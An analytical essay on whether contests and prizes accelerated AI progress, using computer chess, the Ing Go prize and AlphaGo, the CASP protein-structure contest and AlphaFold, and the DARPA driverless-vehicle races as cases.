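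In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. On average, the programs gained 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38 percent a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase is worth about 34 points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar rule, 200 points for each tenfold increase, when it planned the hardware it would need to beat Kasparov.

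The regression doesn't show that contests contributed little, because it credits computing power with the effects of whatever grew alongside it. Over six decades almost everything in computer chess did, including published knowledge, experience and the number of programmers. Thompson and colleagues rest their causal claim on engineers' experiments instead. Those experiments prove that extra computing makes a program stronger, but not that better software contributed only the remaining 12 percent. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that suggests software mattered more, which is that a modern chess program running on one home computer of 1994 would have played at about Kasparov's level. The machines were therefore fast enough three years before Deep Blue won, and only the software was missing, though programmers may have needed faster machines to develop it.

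Contests also influenced which hardware was used for chess. Chip makers would have made computers faster without chess, but public matches gave companies a reason to run chess programs on mainframes and supercomputers, or to design special chess chips, as IBM did for the 480 in Deep Blue. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, and Rybka, running on an ordinary desktop computer, had a rating above every human's in 2006. IBM's effort therefore brought the result forward by at most roughly nine years, and probably less, because winning a match narrowly is easier than achieving a rating above every human's.

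Progress before and after the Fredkin Prize can also be compared, though only crudely. If Chess 4.7 played at between 2000 and 2170 in 1978, the best programs had gained about 57 to 65 rating points a year since 1957, but gained only 26 to 32 a year from 1978 to 2006. This slowdown doesn't prove the prize was useless, because the Belle experiments suggest that rating points get harder to gain above 2000, and the figures for 1957 and 1978 are little better than guesses.

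From 2006 to 2020, with the large prize gone and the champion beaten, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 47 points a year, or about 38 without the 2008 hardware change. The pace therefore did not depend on a grand goal, though it may still have depended on the rating lists and tournaments, which continued, or on sales to customers. Levy had helped Texas Instruments write a chess program for its home computer in the late 1970s, and another early program, Microchess, sold more than 50,000 copies.

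### Go and the unclaimed prize

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A player can have up to 361 legal moves, compared with about 40 in chess, so looking ahead becomes impractical after far fewer moves. Nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring an unfinished position, either. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The 1987 date comes from informed guesses, including a set by the Go programmer David Fotland, because early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

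From the mid-1980s the Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki backed a yearly computer Go tournament. The winning program could play for prizes against strong young players, mostly in their early teens, who gave it a handicap of extra stones at the start. The prizes grew as the handicap shrank, up to 40 million New Taiwan dollars (more than US$1 million) for a win without a handicap.

Programs won some of the smaller prizes. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't change during one three-year period. On average, it fell by a little under one stone a year. When the offer lapsed in 2000, the big prize was unclaimed and programs still needed a large handicap against teenagers.

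The Ing Prize may have attracted too little work to show whether money can buy progress when nobody has a workable method. If entrants thought there was one chance in a hundred that any of them would win the million-dollar top prize before the deadline, it was worth about $10,000 to all of them together. Even in the early 2010s, individuals, pairs and small university groups wrote most Go programs. The top prize broke Shieber's rule that a goal should not be impossibly far off. The intermediate prizes only partly fixed this, because they rewarded small improvements to methods that were not going to win the top prize.

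Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, six years after the Ing prize ended. It needs no formula for scoring positions. The program plays many partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each candidate move leads to a win, and gives more of its remaining trials to the moves that are doing well. On a small 9-by-9 board, programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur. The technique needs fast computers, so a larger prize in the 1990s might still have failed. On the full board, programs on the online server KGS gained about one rank a year from 2007 to 2012. A rank is worth about one handicap stone, so programs improved at about the same pace as in the Ing years, although each stone is harder to gain against stronger players.

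DeepMind, a company owned by Google, built AlphaGo by combining tree search with neural networks that had learned from games how to suggest moves and judge positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015, the first win by a program over a professional without a handicap. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player of all time, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

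Three games against Ke Jie are even weaker evidence than six against Kasparov, but Grace found a way round this. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke Jie in May, a lead of roughly 360 Elo points. If the May version would have won more than about 11 percent of a long series against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half. This assumes that results between programs carry over to games against people, which isn't quite safe, but the margin is large, and 2017 is a much firmer date for Go than any single year is for chess.

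AlphaGo also had far more hardware than its predecessors. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue when it beat Lee. In their Go data, a tenfold increase in computing power added 246 points, almost the same as in chess, but computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation in strength, which leaves more room for new methods. The blogger srconstantin reports AI researcher Miles Brundage's argument that AlphaGo was not very surprising given its hardware, its data and the effort behind it. If that is right, a rich company's decision to work on Go explains a good part of the jump. Like IBM, the company started work when strong programs already existed, and it had more to gain from publicity than from prize money.

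### Very fast fruit flies

Researchers had long called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He already held this view in 1978, when he paid Levy for their bet. He wrote then that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him and all the real progress had come from brute force.

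McCarthy named three habits of human players that chess programs had dropped or never acquired. People consider only a few promising moves, dismiss a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position, and split the board into regions, thinking about each before combining the results. He conceded that programs had played better once they stopped narrowing down which moves to consider, because early programs sometimes discarded good moves. But he complained that tournaments rewarded this change immediately, while the harder research would have taught more.

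Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces how brute-force search came to dominate computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two kinds of program, one that examines every move to a fixed depth and one that selects moves as people do. He preferred the second and expected brute force to be slow and weak. But brute-force minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with every new computer. After a minimax program, Chess 4.0, won the early championships, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. Tournaments let them show steady gains while the rest of AI was disappointing its funders, and Ensmenger thinks the Fredkin Prize narrowed the work further. He also suggests that competition and prize money help explain why researchers never got a satisfactory account of how Deep Blue worked. The friendly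 exchange that Levy remembered from the 1970s had ended once IBM was trying to beat the world champion.

In *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a set of contributions to a conference debate, the games researcher Jonathan Schaeffer replied for the builders by listing the power of brute-force search first among the things that chess had taught AI. This is a reasonable reply, because Shannon and McCarthy had both expected selective, human-like play to win, and open competition showed that brute force was the stronger approach to chess for several decades. Without tournaments, researchers might have kept preferring the approach they found more interesting.

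It is also doubtful that anyone would have funded the science McCarthy wanted. In the 1970s he told a DARPA manager how a student's chess program could help with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager agreed, but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support.

McCarthy proposed holding tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical personal computers. The Swedish list is a mild version of this, since its programs run on standard hardware, but it did not produce the kind of program he had in mind. Rybka was still a tree-search engine that learned nothing. The 1991 panel included a different proposal, for a tournament that would encourage programs that learn by preventing people from tuning a program's scoring rules by hand.

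For a long time, learning programs would have done badly in ordinary tournaments. Giraffe, a 2015 chess program that used deep neural networks, was rated 2412, no better than conventional programs of the late 1990s. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, reached nearly 3500 while relying more on judging positions well than on searching deeply. Kasparov has since cited it as proof that chess can still serve as a laboratory for studying thought. The method came from DeepMind's work on Go, where brute-force search had never worked well enough to displace other approaches.

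## CASP and protein structure prediction

After Go, DeepMind turned to predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem on which biologists had been holding a contest since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply, but finding the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. Research on computing the shape from the sequence alone goes back to the 1970s, as Randolph notes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

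Nobody can work out a protein's shape unaided, so programs cannot be measured against human players as they are in chess. CASP compares their predictions with laboratory measurements instead. The contest accepts both automatic servers and expert groups that use their judgement to adjust their programs' output. For much of its history, the methods with human input did better, but in 2024 a server produced the best results on single proteins, according to the organisers' overview by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

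### How a round works

CASP stands for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, founded it with Krzysztof Fidelis and still chairs it. The rules that CASP (2026) published for its seventeenth round describe a cycle that takes most of a year:

1. Laboratories that are about to make a structure public offer it as a target. They agree to keep the data out of papers, talks and public archives until the predictions are in.
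2. The organisers release the sequence. In 2026 they released targets from late April to the end of July.
3. Research groups send in predicted coordinates before the deadline.
4. The laboratories hand over the measured coordinates, and independent assessors compare the predictions with them. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.
5. Everyone meets at a conference in December or thereabouts, and a scientific journal publishes the results. A group that sends no description of its method gets no talk and no recognition from the assessors.

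CASP gets its secret answers from an unusual source, laboratories that donate protein structures they have not yet published. By CASP's count, they have donated 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, and each took experimental work that no contest organiser could afford to commission. A program can't have memorised an unpublished structure, but it may have access to the structure of a close evolutionary relative, which modellers call a template. Copying from a template is much easier than predicting a shape without one.

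### The score

CASP's best-known measure is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks one marker atom in each amino acid. It finds the largest percentage of these atoms that it can bring within 1 ångström of their measured positions, then repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

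GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids places 50 of them within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 70 within 2, 85 within 4 and 95 within 8, the score is (50 + 70 + 85 + 95)/4, or 75 out of 100.

An average error can make a good prediction look bad. If a program places 80 amino acids perfectly but misplaces the last 20 by 30 ångströms, the root-mean-square error with the correct part lined up is over 13 ångströms. GDT_TS gives the same prediction a score of 80. But the score stops registering improvement once every atom is within 1 ångström, and the laboratory measurements are uncertain too. Methods may therefore still be improving in some respects when scores level off near the top of the scale.

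### From 1994 to 2024

In the early rounds, assessors asked whether the methods were useful at all. Progress on proteins with unfamiliar folds was still modest at the sixth round in 2004. *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB*, an article on PDB-101, the outreach site of the Protein Data Bank (the public archive of measured structures), puts average precision at around 20 percent for decades, with significant gains only in 2016 and 2018. A single figure is crude, since targets with a good template were always much easier than targets without one. In 2016, models built from templates also became more accurate overall, as did programs' estimates of their own errors, according to the overview of that round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*.

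Much of the improvement in the late 2010s came from better ways of inferring structure from evolutionary history. Suppose positions 12 and 80 of a chain touch in the folded protein, and a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 12. The protein may stop working unless the amino acid at position 80 changes to a smaller one. If the two positions tend to change together across thousands of related sequences, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Enough of these pairs determine the protein's shape. Neural networks were much better than earlier statistical methods at detecting these patterns.

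DeepMind first entered in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used a neural network to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids and a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted those distances. That year, for the first time, entrants computed the overall fold of most proteins correctly. DeepMind rebuilt the system for 2020. AlphaFold 2 took in the related sequences, inferred relations between positions, and produced atomic coordinates directly, feeding its output back in several times to refine it. The median of the best scores on each target rose above 90, and many predictions were about as accurate as structures determined by experiment. Moult said that the program had "largely solved" the problem for single proteins.

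The next jump was in predicting complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. CASP had tested complexes as a separate category since 2014 without a comparable jump. The score for this category combines the share of true contacts between chains that a program finds with the share of its predicted contacts that are true. It rose enormously in 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the rise directly to AlphaFold methods.

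In 2024, 110 groups from 22 countries used 200 methods to make over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. Accuracy on single proteins barely changed from 2022, though there were fewer bad failures. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' report on single proteins, found that at least one group had predicted the right fold for every one of these targets. The organisers think most single-protein predictions now match the measurements as closely as measurement error allows.

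That explanation doesn't apply to complexes, where the median contact score was about 0.8 and there is probably still room for improvement. More than 30 percent of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, and each group predicted only about a quarter of the highly challenging ones correctly, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Easier targets may also account for part of the small gain since 2022.

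Most of the two hundred methods contained some version of AlphaFold, so the search was narrower than their number suggests. In most categories, the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. Contest theory predicts this problem when all entrants start from the leader's method. One group also gave every entrant about 8,000 ready-made candidate structures for many of the targets. These helped weaker groups catch up but did not generally bring predictions closer to the experimental structures, so a lack of computing power to generate more such candidates probably did not hold the leaders back.

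### The funding lapse and the 2026 round

The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences paid for the organisers' work until its funding lapsed in 2025, and a gift from Google DeepMind then helped to keep CASP running. The gift was awkward because CASP is useful only as long as people trust its judging, and DeepMind had made AlphaFold, the program on which most entrants relied. The secret answers and independent assessors give some protection, as does the choice of targets, which the organisers made about as unfavourable to AlphaFold as they could.

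In their call for 2026 targets, CASP's organizers asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, predicts badly ("If it struggles, we want it"). They created a separate category for immune complexes and asked for large proteins, membrane proteins and proteins with few known relatives. They also kept the categories for RNA, for drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and for molecules that switch between several shapes. This fits Shieber's advice to set goals beyond the state of the art, but it makes results harder to compare across years. If the average score falls in 2026, harder targets could be the whole reason.

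The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, using information from the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, that a joint team from the centre and Nankai University came first for single proteins, immune complexes and the overall score on complexes. The team also most accurately predicted how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side, evaluates the candidate structures and picks the best. This is a sensible way to build on the 2024 results, when the group with the best prediction often differed from target to target, but it sounds more like careful selection among existing methods than a new principle.

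These are ranks, which are weak evidence of accuracy. In CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* for 2024, the organisers work out how many standard deviations each group stands above the average entrant on each target, then add up the positive results. The winner, Vfold, collected 26.4 points over 32 targets. A group can finish first under this system even if nearly all its structures are wrong, provided everybody else's are worse. We therefore can't tell from the first places in Rome whether the levelling off of 2024 has ended.

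### RNA under the same rules

Like proteins, RNA molecules are chains, though they are built from four kinds of unit rather than 20, and many fold into complicated shapes. The organisers added RNA to CASP in 2022, hoping that the methods that had worked for proteins would also work for RNA. The two make an unusually good comparison because the organisers, the secrecy and many of the entrants are the same.

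The methods used for proteins did not carry over to RNA. CASP had 42 RNA targets in 2024, and almost every prediction made without a template was poor. The best deep learning entries did no better than traditional ones, which use physical rules or assemble known pieces. Programs usually got the standard pairings between RNA units right, which form the molecule's double-helical stretches, but they did very badly on the irregular pairings that help hold the helices in place. For one target, the closest prediction had none of the six irregular pairs in the real structure and added one that wasn't there. Vfold's winning method combined a physics-based approach with AlphaFold 3.

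Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. At that rate, it would take almost 1,300 years to add 150,000, the number of structures of all kinds it held when DeepMind trained AlphaFold.

| | Proteins, up to 2020 | RNA, up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind contests | CASP since 1994 | RNA-Puzzles since about 2011, CASP since 2022 |
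| Measured structures | Most of an archive of over 150,000 | A tiny share of the archive, with 116 RNA-only additions in 2024 |
| Deep learning against older methods | Far ahead | No better |
| Best predictions | Median GDT_TS above 90 | Mostly poor without a template |

Attention from researchers might instead explain the difference. RNA had its own blind contest, RNA-Puzzles, for over a decade before CASP took it up, but a much smaller community worked on it. A 2025 contest partly tested this explanation. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, drew more than 1,700 teams to predict 43 unreleased RNA structures. Lee, He and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, found that the top three entries scored within statistical error of the CASP winners. The best of them searched for templates and used no deep learning.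 If a lack of attention had been the main obstacle, one would expect so many teams to produce an entry that beat the specialists, although a single contest gives newcomers little time to invent a method.

The comparison has other weaknesses. RNA may be harder to predict, since its shape depends on irregular contacts and on surrounding ions that simple scoring rules miss. Proteins had also been through thirteen rounds of CASP before AlphaFold 2 won, while RNA had been through one before 2024. And the shortage of RNA data is itself partly a result of less attention. Biologists have measured few RNA structures partly because the work is expensive, but also because for decades more of them were interested in proteins.

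Immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to a virus protein, provide a second comparison that avoids some of these problems. Antibodies are proteins, the same groups try to predict their structures, and the archive contains many protein structures to learn from. But an antibody and a virus protein have not evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences contain no hints about where the two touch. Predictions of these complexes are also poor, and neither RNA's chemistry nor a lack of interest can explain why. This suggests that evolutionary data accounts for a large part of AlphaFold's success.

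By 2026, researchers had begun to address the data shortage. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, described RNAbpFlow, a model from Virginia Tech that needs no database of related sequences. In a blind test it predicted 12 of 14 RNA structures correctly, against 8 for AlphaFold 3, though methods with rich evolutionary data still did somewhat better on larger molecules. RNAbpFlow does require a list of which bases pair up, and these pairings are often uncertain. In one example from a July talk by Miao and Westhof (2026), *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, the best of six pairing programs found only 14 of 27 true pairs. A Chinese team instead trained a model called structRFM on about 21 million RNA sequences with computer-predicted pairings. Zhou (2026) reported in *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型* that adding structRFM's output to a structure predictor improved the three-dimensional results.

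Attention had also shifted toward RNA. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP counted 103 groups contributing RNA predictions, compared with 99 for single protein chains. The RNAbpFlow team planned to contribute RNA predictions too. But none of the first places Mao and Yang list is for predicting the structure of RNA on its own, so the Rome rankings they report can't show whether deep learning now outperforms other methods at that task. As of July, Miao and Westhof still thought much of the best practical performance came from reusing known structures.

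### Did CASP cause the breakthrough?

The best evidence that it did is DeepMind's choice of problem. Moult told Randolph that the company picked protein structure because "they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way", to themselves as much as to the world. DeepMind could have tested its program privately by training on structures released before some date and predicting later ones. Its researchers would have learned roughly how well they were doing, but the results would not have convinced many biologists, who had heard claims of success before and could not rule out that a company had tuned its program to the answers. CASP still tests such claims. Its organisers note that people have claimed that deep learning solved RNA structure too, but the blind tests showed otherwise.

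CASP's requirement that entrants describe their methods may have mattered nearly as much, since everyone began each round knowing roughly what had won the last one. By Moult's account, CASP was part of the reason DeepMind chose proteins, but he founded the contest and is describing another organisation's motives. His account also doesn't establish that DeepMind would have worked on something else without CASP.

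The Protein Data Bank's outreach site makes a rival claim, that the archive made AlphaFold possible because AlphaFold learned its patterns from the archive's structures. The Protein Data Bank also has an interest in claiming credit, but the RNA results support its claim. So does Zheng (2026), *Dream-Folding-Bench*, a December 2026 benchmark that tests how well general-purpose coding agents predict protein structures. The agents do reasonably well when they can consult sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they can't.

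Timing helps a little to separate these explanations. CASP ran in much the same form from 1994, and scores on hard targets barely improved for about two decades, so the contest can't have been sufficient. The archive and the sequence databases grew gradually over the same period. They had probably become large enough by the mid-2010s, when scores began to climb before DeepMind had entered. Those gains came from the kind of work that a GoldLab Foundation talk abstract credits for the major breakthroughs in modelling, coevolution analysis together with machine learning. Between 2018 and 2020 scores rose sharply, though neither the contest nor the data changed much. The new network, and the well-funded team that built it, are the obvious explanation for that rise.

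CASP, then, probably made accurate structure prediction arrive earlier. Suppose that academic groups, improving as they did in 2016, would have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2026. DeepMind's entry then saved six years. If there was an even chance that DeepMind would not have worked on proteins without CASP, the contest's expected contribution through that one decision is three years. Both the 2026 date and the even chance are guesses. Outside researchers have since reproduced much of AlphaFold's work, but only after DeepMind had shown that it was possible, so their speed is a poor guide to how long they would have taken alone.

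A type of molecule with plentiful data but no contest would provide stronger evidence. CASP offers only a partial example, the drug-like molecules that bind to proteins. It introduced this category only as a pilot in 2022, although another organisation had already run assessments for some years. In 2024 the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 on these targets as a control, and it comfortably beat every participating group. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, and about half its predictions were accurate enough for a working chemist to use. This success evidently did not require a long series of CASP rounds, at least once a method developed for proteins existed. But the test was easy because the archive already held related structures for many of the compounds, and other researchers have found that accuracy drops sharply on new kinds of complex.

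A team can also leave a well-defined problem once it has solved it. In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold group, and the company told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Moult was not surprised. He said that, from DeepMind's point of view, they had done it and now had to decide what to do next. He also listed problems that remain unsolved, including how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. CASP's organisers put these problems into the 2026 round. They are harder to score, because a protein with many shapes has no single right answer to compare a prediction with, and that may make them less attractive to another company looking for a clear success.

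## The DARPA Grand Challenge and the Netflix Prize

Unlike CASP, which ranks its entrants in round after round, the DARPA Grand Challenge and the Netflix Prize were inducement prizes with a fixed goal and a deadline. DARPA wanted a driverless vehicle to cross about 140 miles of desert in under ten hours, and its legal authority to award prizes expired in September 2007. Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, wanted predictions of its customers' film ratings with 10 percent less error than its own program's predictions, and gave entrants five years. Teams reached each goal in under three years.

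### Three races

DARPA announced its race in early 2003, with $1 million for the winner. It expected perhaps half a dozen teams and received 106 applications. On 13 March 2004, fifteen vehicles set off from Barstow, California, on a 142-mile route. The New Atlantis reported that six of them went nowhere and five more stopped within two miles. Sandstorm, a Humvee converted by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went farthest, covering about 7.4 miles. Accounts differ on whether it took a bend too fast, lost traction or caught fire, though all three may have happened.

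The next day DARPA announced a second race, and later doubled the prize to $2 million. 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile course, and five completed it, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, with Sandstorm 11 minutes behind. The fifth finisher, a huge truck called TerraMax, idled overnight in the desert and finished the next day.

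The rest of the field improved too. The median vehicle travelled less than two miles in 2004, and 26 miles in 2005 according to the distances in DARPA's (2006) report to Congress. Better selection may explain part of the rise, because DARPA chose the 2005 starters from nearly twice as many applicants, after watching their videos, visiting 118 teams and holding an eight-day trial. The courses also differed, but neither explanation could account for most of a gain this large.

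The third race, the Urban Challenge of 2007, took place in a mock city in Victorville, California. Eleven vehicles had to cover about 60 miles among moving traffic while obeying California's driving rules, and six completed the course. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from a team led by Carnegie Mellon, won. *Autonomous driving in urban environments* describes how its software divided driving into three layers. The first chose which streets to take, the second decided when to change lanes or whose turn it was at a junction, and the third picked the exact path around obstacles.

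### What changed between the first two races

Before both desert races, DARPA told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could complete the course. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) say this led the Stanford team to treat the race as a software problem.

Stanley's software worked roughly as follows:

1. It estimated the vehicle's position and speed from satellite signals, motion sensors and the turning of the wheels.
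2. Five lasers on the roof, tilted at slightly different angles, scanned the ground up to 25 metres ahead, and the software marked each patch as drivable or not.
3. A camera looked further ahead. The software took the ground that the lasers had just found safe, learned what it looked like in the camera image, and searched for similar ground in the distance.
4. A planner chose a path and a speed, slowing down on rough ground or when the camera could not confirm a clear road.

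The third step let Stanley go faster than 25 miles an hour, because the lasers alone did not reach far enough ahead for it to stop in time. Learning from the camera may have won Stanley the race. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera, Stanley would probably still have finished, but in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm.

Finishing the race depended on reliability, which the Stanford team measured during testing as the average distance Stanley drove before a person had to intervene. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Nobody had to intervene in the last 418 miles before the qualifying trial.

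These figures help explain why the result looked so sudden. If failures occur at random, on average once every m miles, the chance of completing a 132-mile course without one is e^(−132/m). That chance is about one in 700 when m is 20 miles, and reaches one half only when m is about 190 miles. A team could therefore make its vehicle twenty times as reliable and still have almost no chance of finishing, then improve it another tenfold and have about an even chance. Because the only pass mark was finishing the course, the early improvement hardly affected the results, while the later improvement changed them suddenly.

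The Red Team prepared differently, with extensive mapping. Scientific American reported that in 2004 the team's 14 "route editors" went over every metre of the course on maps and satellite images before the start. Stuart Brown's *Send in the Robots*, a Fortune article from January 2005, reports that its students compiled tens of terabytes of map data for that year's race. The team also added a second vehicle with electronic controls and mounted its main sensor on a platform that held it steady over bumps. Maps alone would not have been enough. At Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest part of the course, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the centre line that DARPA had supplied, and Thrun and colleagues think it probably would not have finished if it had followed the line exactly.

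Two vehicles built on quite different approaches finished 11 minutes apart. The Gray Team's vehicle, entered by an insurance company in Louisiana, came fourth in seven and a half hours. When several groups reach a goal on the same day by different methods, the goal was probably within reach of anyone who did enough engineering and testing. This fits the possibility that a sponsor picks a task that is nearly solved, though the 2004 race showed that nobody had yet done the remaining work.

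DARPA credits the competition for the rapid improvement, which is plausible in Stanford's case. The team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, and won fifteen months later. But its leaders had years of experience in robotics. Sebastian Thrun had been a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where his colleague Mike Montemerlo earned his doctorate under Red Whittaker, the leader of the Red Team (Watzman 2005). They spent the fifteen months applying experience they already had to a desert course.

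### What the teams spent

Most teams kept no public accounts, but a few budget figures are available. Thrun told Tweney in *Eyes on the Prize* that Stanley cost about $500,000. The Gray Team had 12 people and a budget of $650,000, according to PBS NOVA's *Meet the Teams*. A Berkeley group, which entered a self-balancing motorcycle and did not qualify, had $193,000, according to PBS NOVA's *Blue Team*. The Red Team had more than 100 people and gave its budget as "priceless" in PBS NOVA's *Red Team*.

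The three known budgets average about $450,000. If each of the 43 teams in the qualifying trial spent that much, the total was about $19 million, nearly ten times the purse. Three budgets are a very small sample, and many of the weaker teams must have spent less, but these sums probably leave out most of the work of students and volunteers. Reddy (2019), in *Grand Challenges of AI*, says that teams in such contests often spend more than the purse between them, and it is hard to see how these teams could have spent less than the purse.

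In contest theory, total spending should stay below the value of winning, so the teams must have wanted something besides the $2 million. Thrun said his sponsors paid because the race was a unique and very big event, and he told Tweney that he could not have raised the money for the fifth Grand Challenge, or the 25th. A partner at the venture capital firm that backed Stanley named other benefits, including links between universities and industry and more interest in robotics. A sponsor got some of these benefits whether or not its team won.

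The third race suggests that Thrun was right about repetition. In 2005 DARPA had barred teams from charging their costs to government contracts. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that DARPA gave some teams research contracts in 2007, and *R&D, DARPA Style* (Kash, 2007) reports that it added prizes of $1 million for second place and $500,000 for third. The harder task may also have made outside money necessary. Either way, the prize money no longer attracted enough private funding to pay for the work DARPA wanted.

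The races were also expensive for DARPA. It reported spending $7.8 million on staff, tracking equipment and route surveys for the 2005 race, almost four times the $2 million prize. Tweney gives a total of $22 million, which may include costs that the report left out. Based on its own figures, which come to $9.8 million with the prize, DARPA still probably paid for less than half of the combined effort.

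### From the desert to driverless taxis

Google recruited Thrun and Chris Urmson to start its driverless car project in 2009, according to Car Revs Daily. Urmson had been one of the Red Team's leaders and later the technical head of the team behind Boss. Anthony Levandowski, who had led the motorcycle team, joined them. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix.

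Team DAD, led by the inventor David Hall, came twelfth in 2005 after covering 26 miles. Its vehicle carried a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. Hall's company, Velodyne, developed the sensor into a product that most of the 2007 finishers used, and Google put it on its early cars. Stanley's five lasers were fixed and pointed forward, though some popular accounts mistakenly place Hall's sensor on that car. Only the winner received prize money, so Hall got none for what was arguably the most useful device in the race.

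By mid-2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to R&D World. Its cars had driven 96 million miles without a driver, with or without passengers. Baidu's service in China had passed 11 million rides in total, while Tesla had only begun a small trial in Austin. Those figures are more than a year old, and the services have probably grown since. They are commercial services, but they operate only in chosen cities, and their cars are still some way from being able to drive wherever a person can.

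The desert races left out most of what makes city driving hard. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points that defined the course, with the corridor width and speed limit for each stretch, so the vehicles did not have to choose a route. They also met no moving traffic, because officials stopped slower vehicles to let faster ones pass. Thrun and colleagues say that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

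The 2007 race added moving cars, but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Campbell, How and Murray drew on their experience in that race for their review, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, and still devoted part of it to long-term research problems. Recognizing pedestrians, which the race had not tested, mattered a great deal later. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software detected something in the road but failed to classify it as a person, while the human supervisor was distracted.

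### How long did driving take?

Driving has no rating scale like the one in chess, which covers beginners, champions and machines. Comparisons of human and machine drivers depend heavily on which events one counts.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA announces its prize, 2003 | Stanley finishes the desert course, 2005 | About 2½ |
| Raj Reddy sets the accident-avoiding car as a challenge for AI, 1988 | Stanley's win, which Reddy counts as success | 17 |
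| Stanley's win, 2005 | Waymo opens driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix, 2020 | 15 |
| A Carnegie Mellon van steers itself for most of a trip across the United States, 1995 | The same Phoenix opening | 25 |

Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, proposed his challenge in a presidential address to an AI society. He asked for cars that would cut the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90 percent. He wrote in his 2019 slides that the 2005 race "decided" the challenge, but Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, judged only that "more than half the journey" was complete. Mani has the better case, because deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 51 percent between 1988 and 2018, and much of that drop came from airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving.

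Stanley's win is therefore better treated as the point where machines entered the range of human driving ability than as the point where they passed the top of it. The course took about six hours at DARPA's speed limits, and any competent driver in a pickup truck could have followed it. The limits also prevented the race from showing how good a vehicle was. For 68 percent of the distance, those limits or safe cornering speeds calculated in advance determined Stanley's speed, so a much better vehicle would not have finished much sooner.

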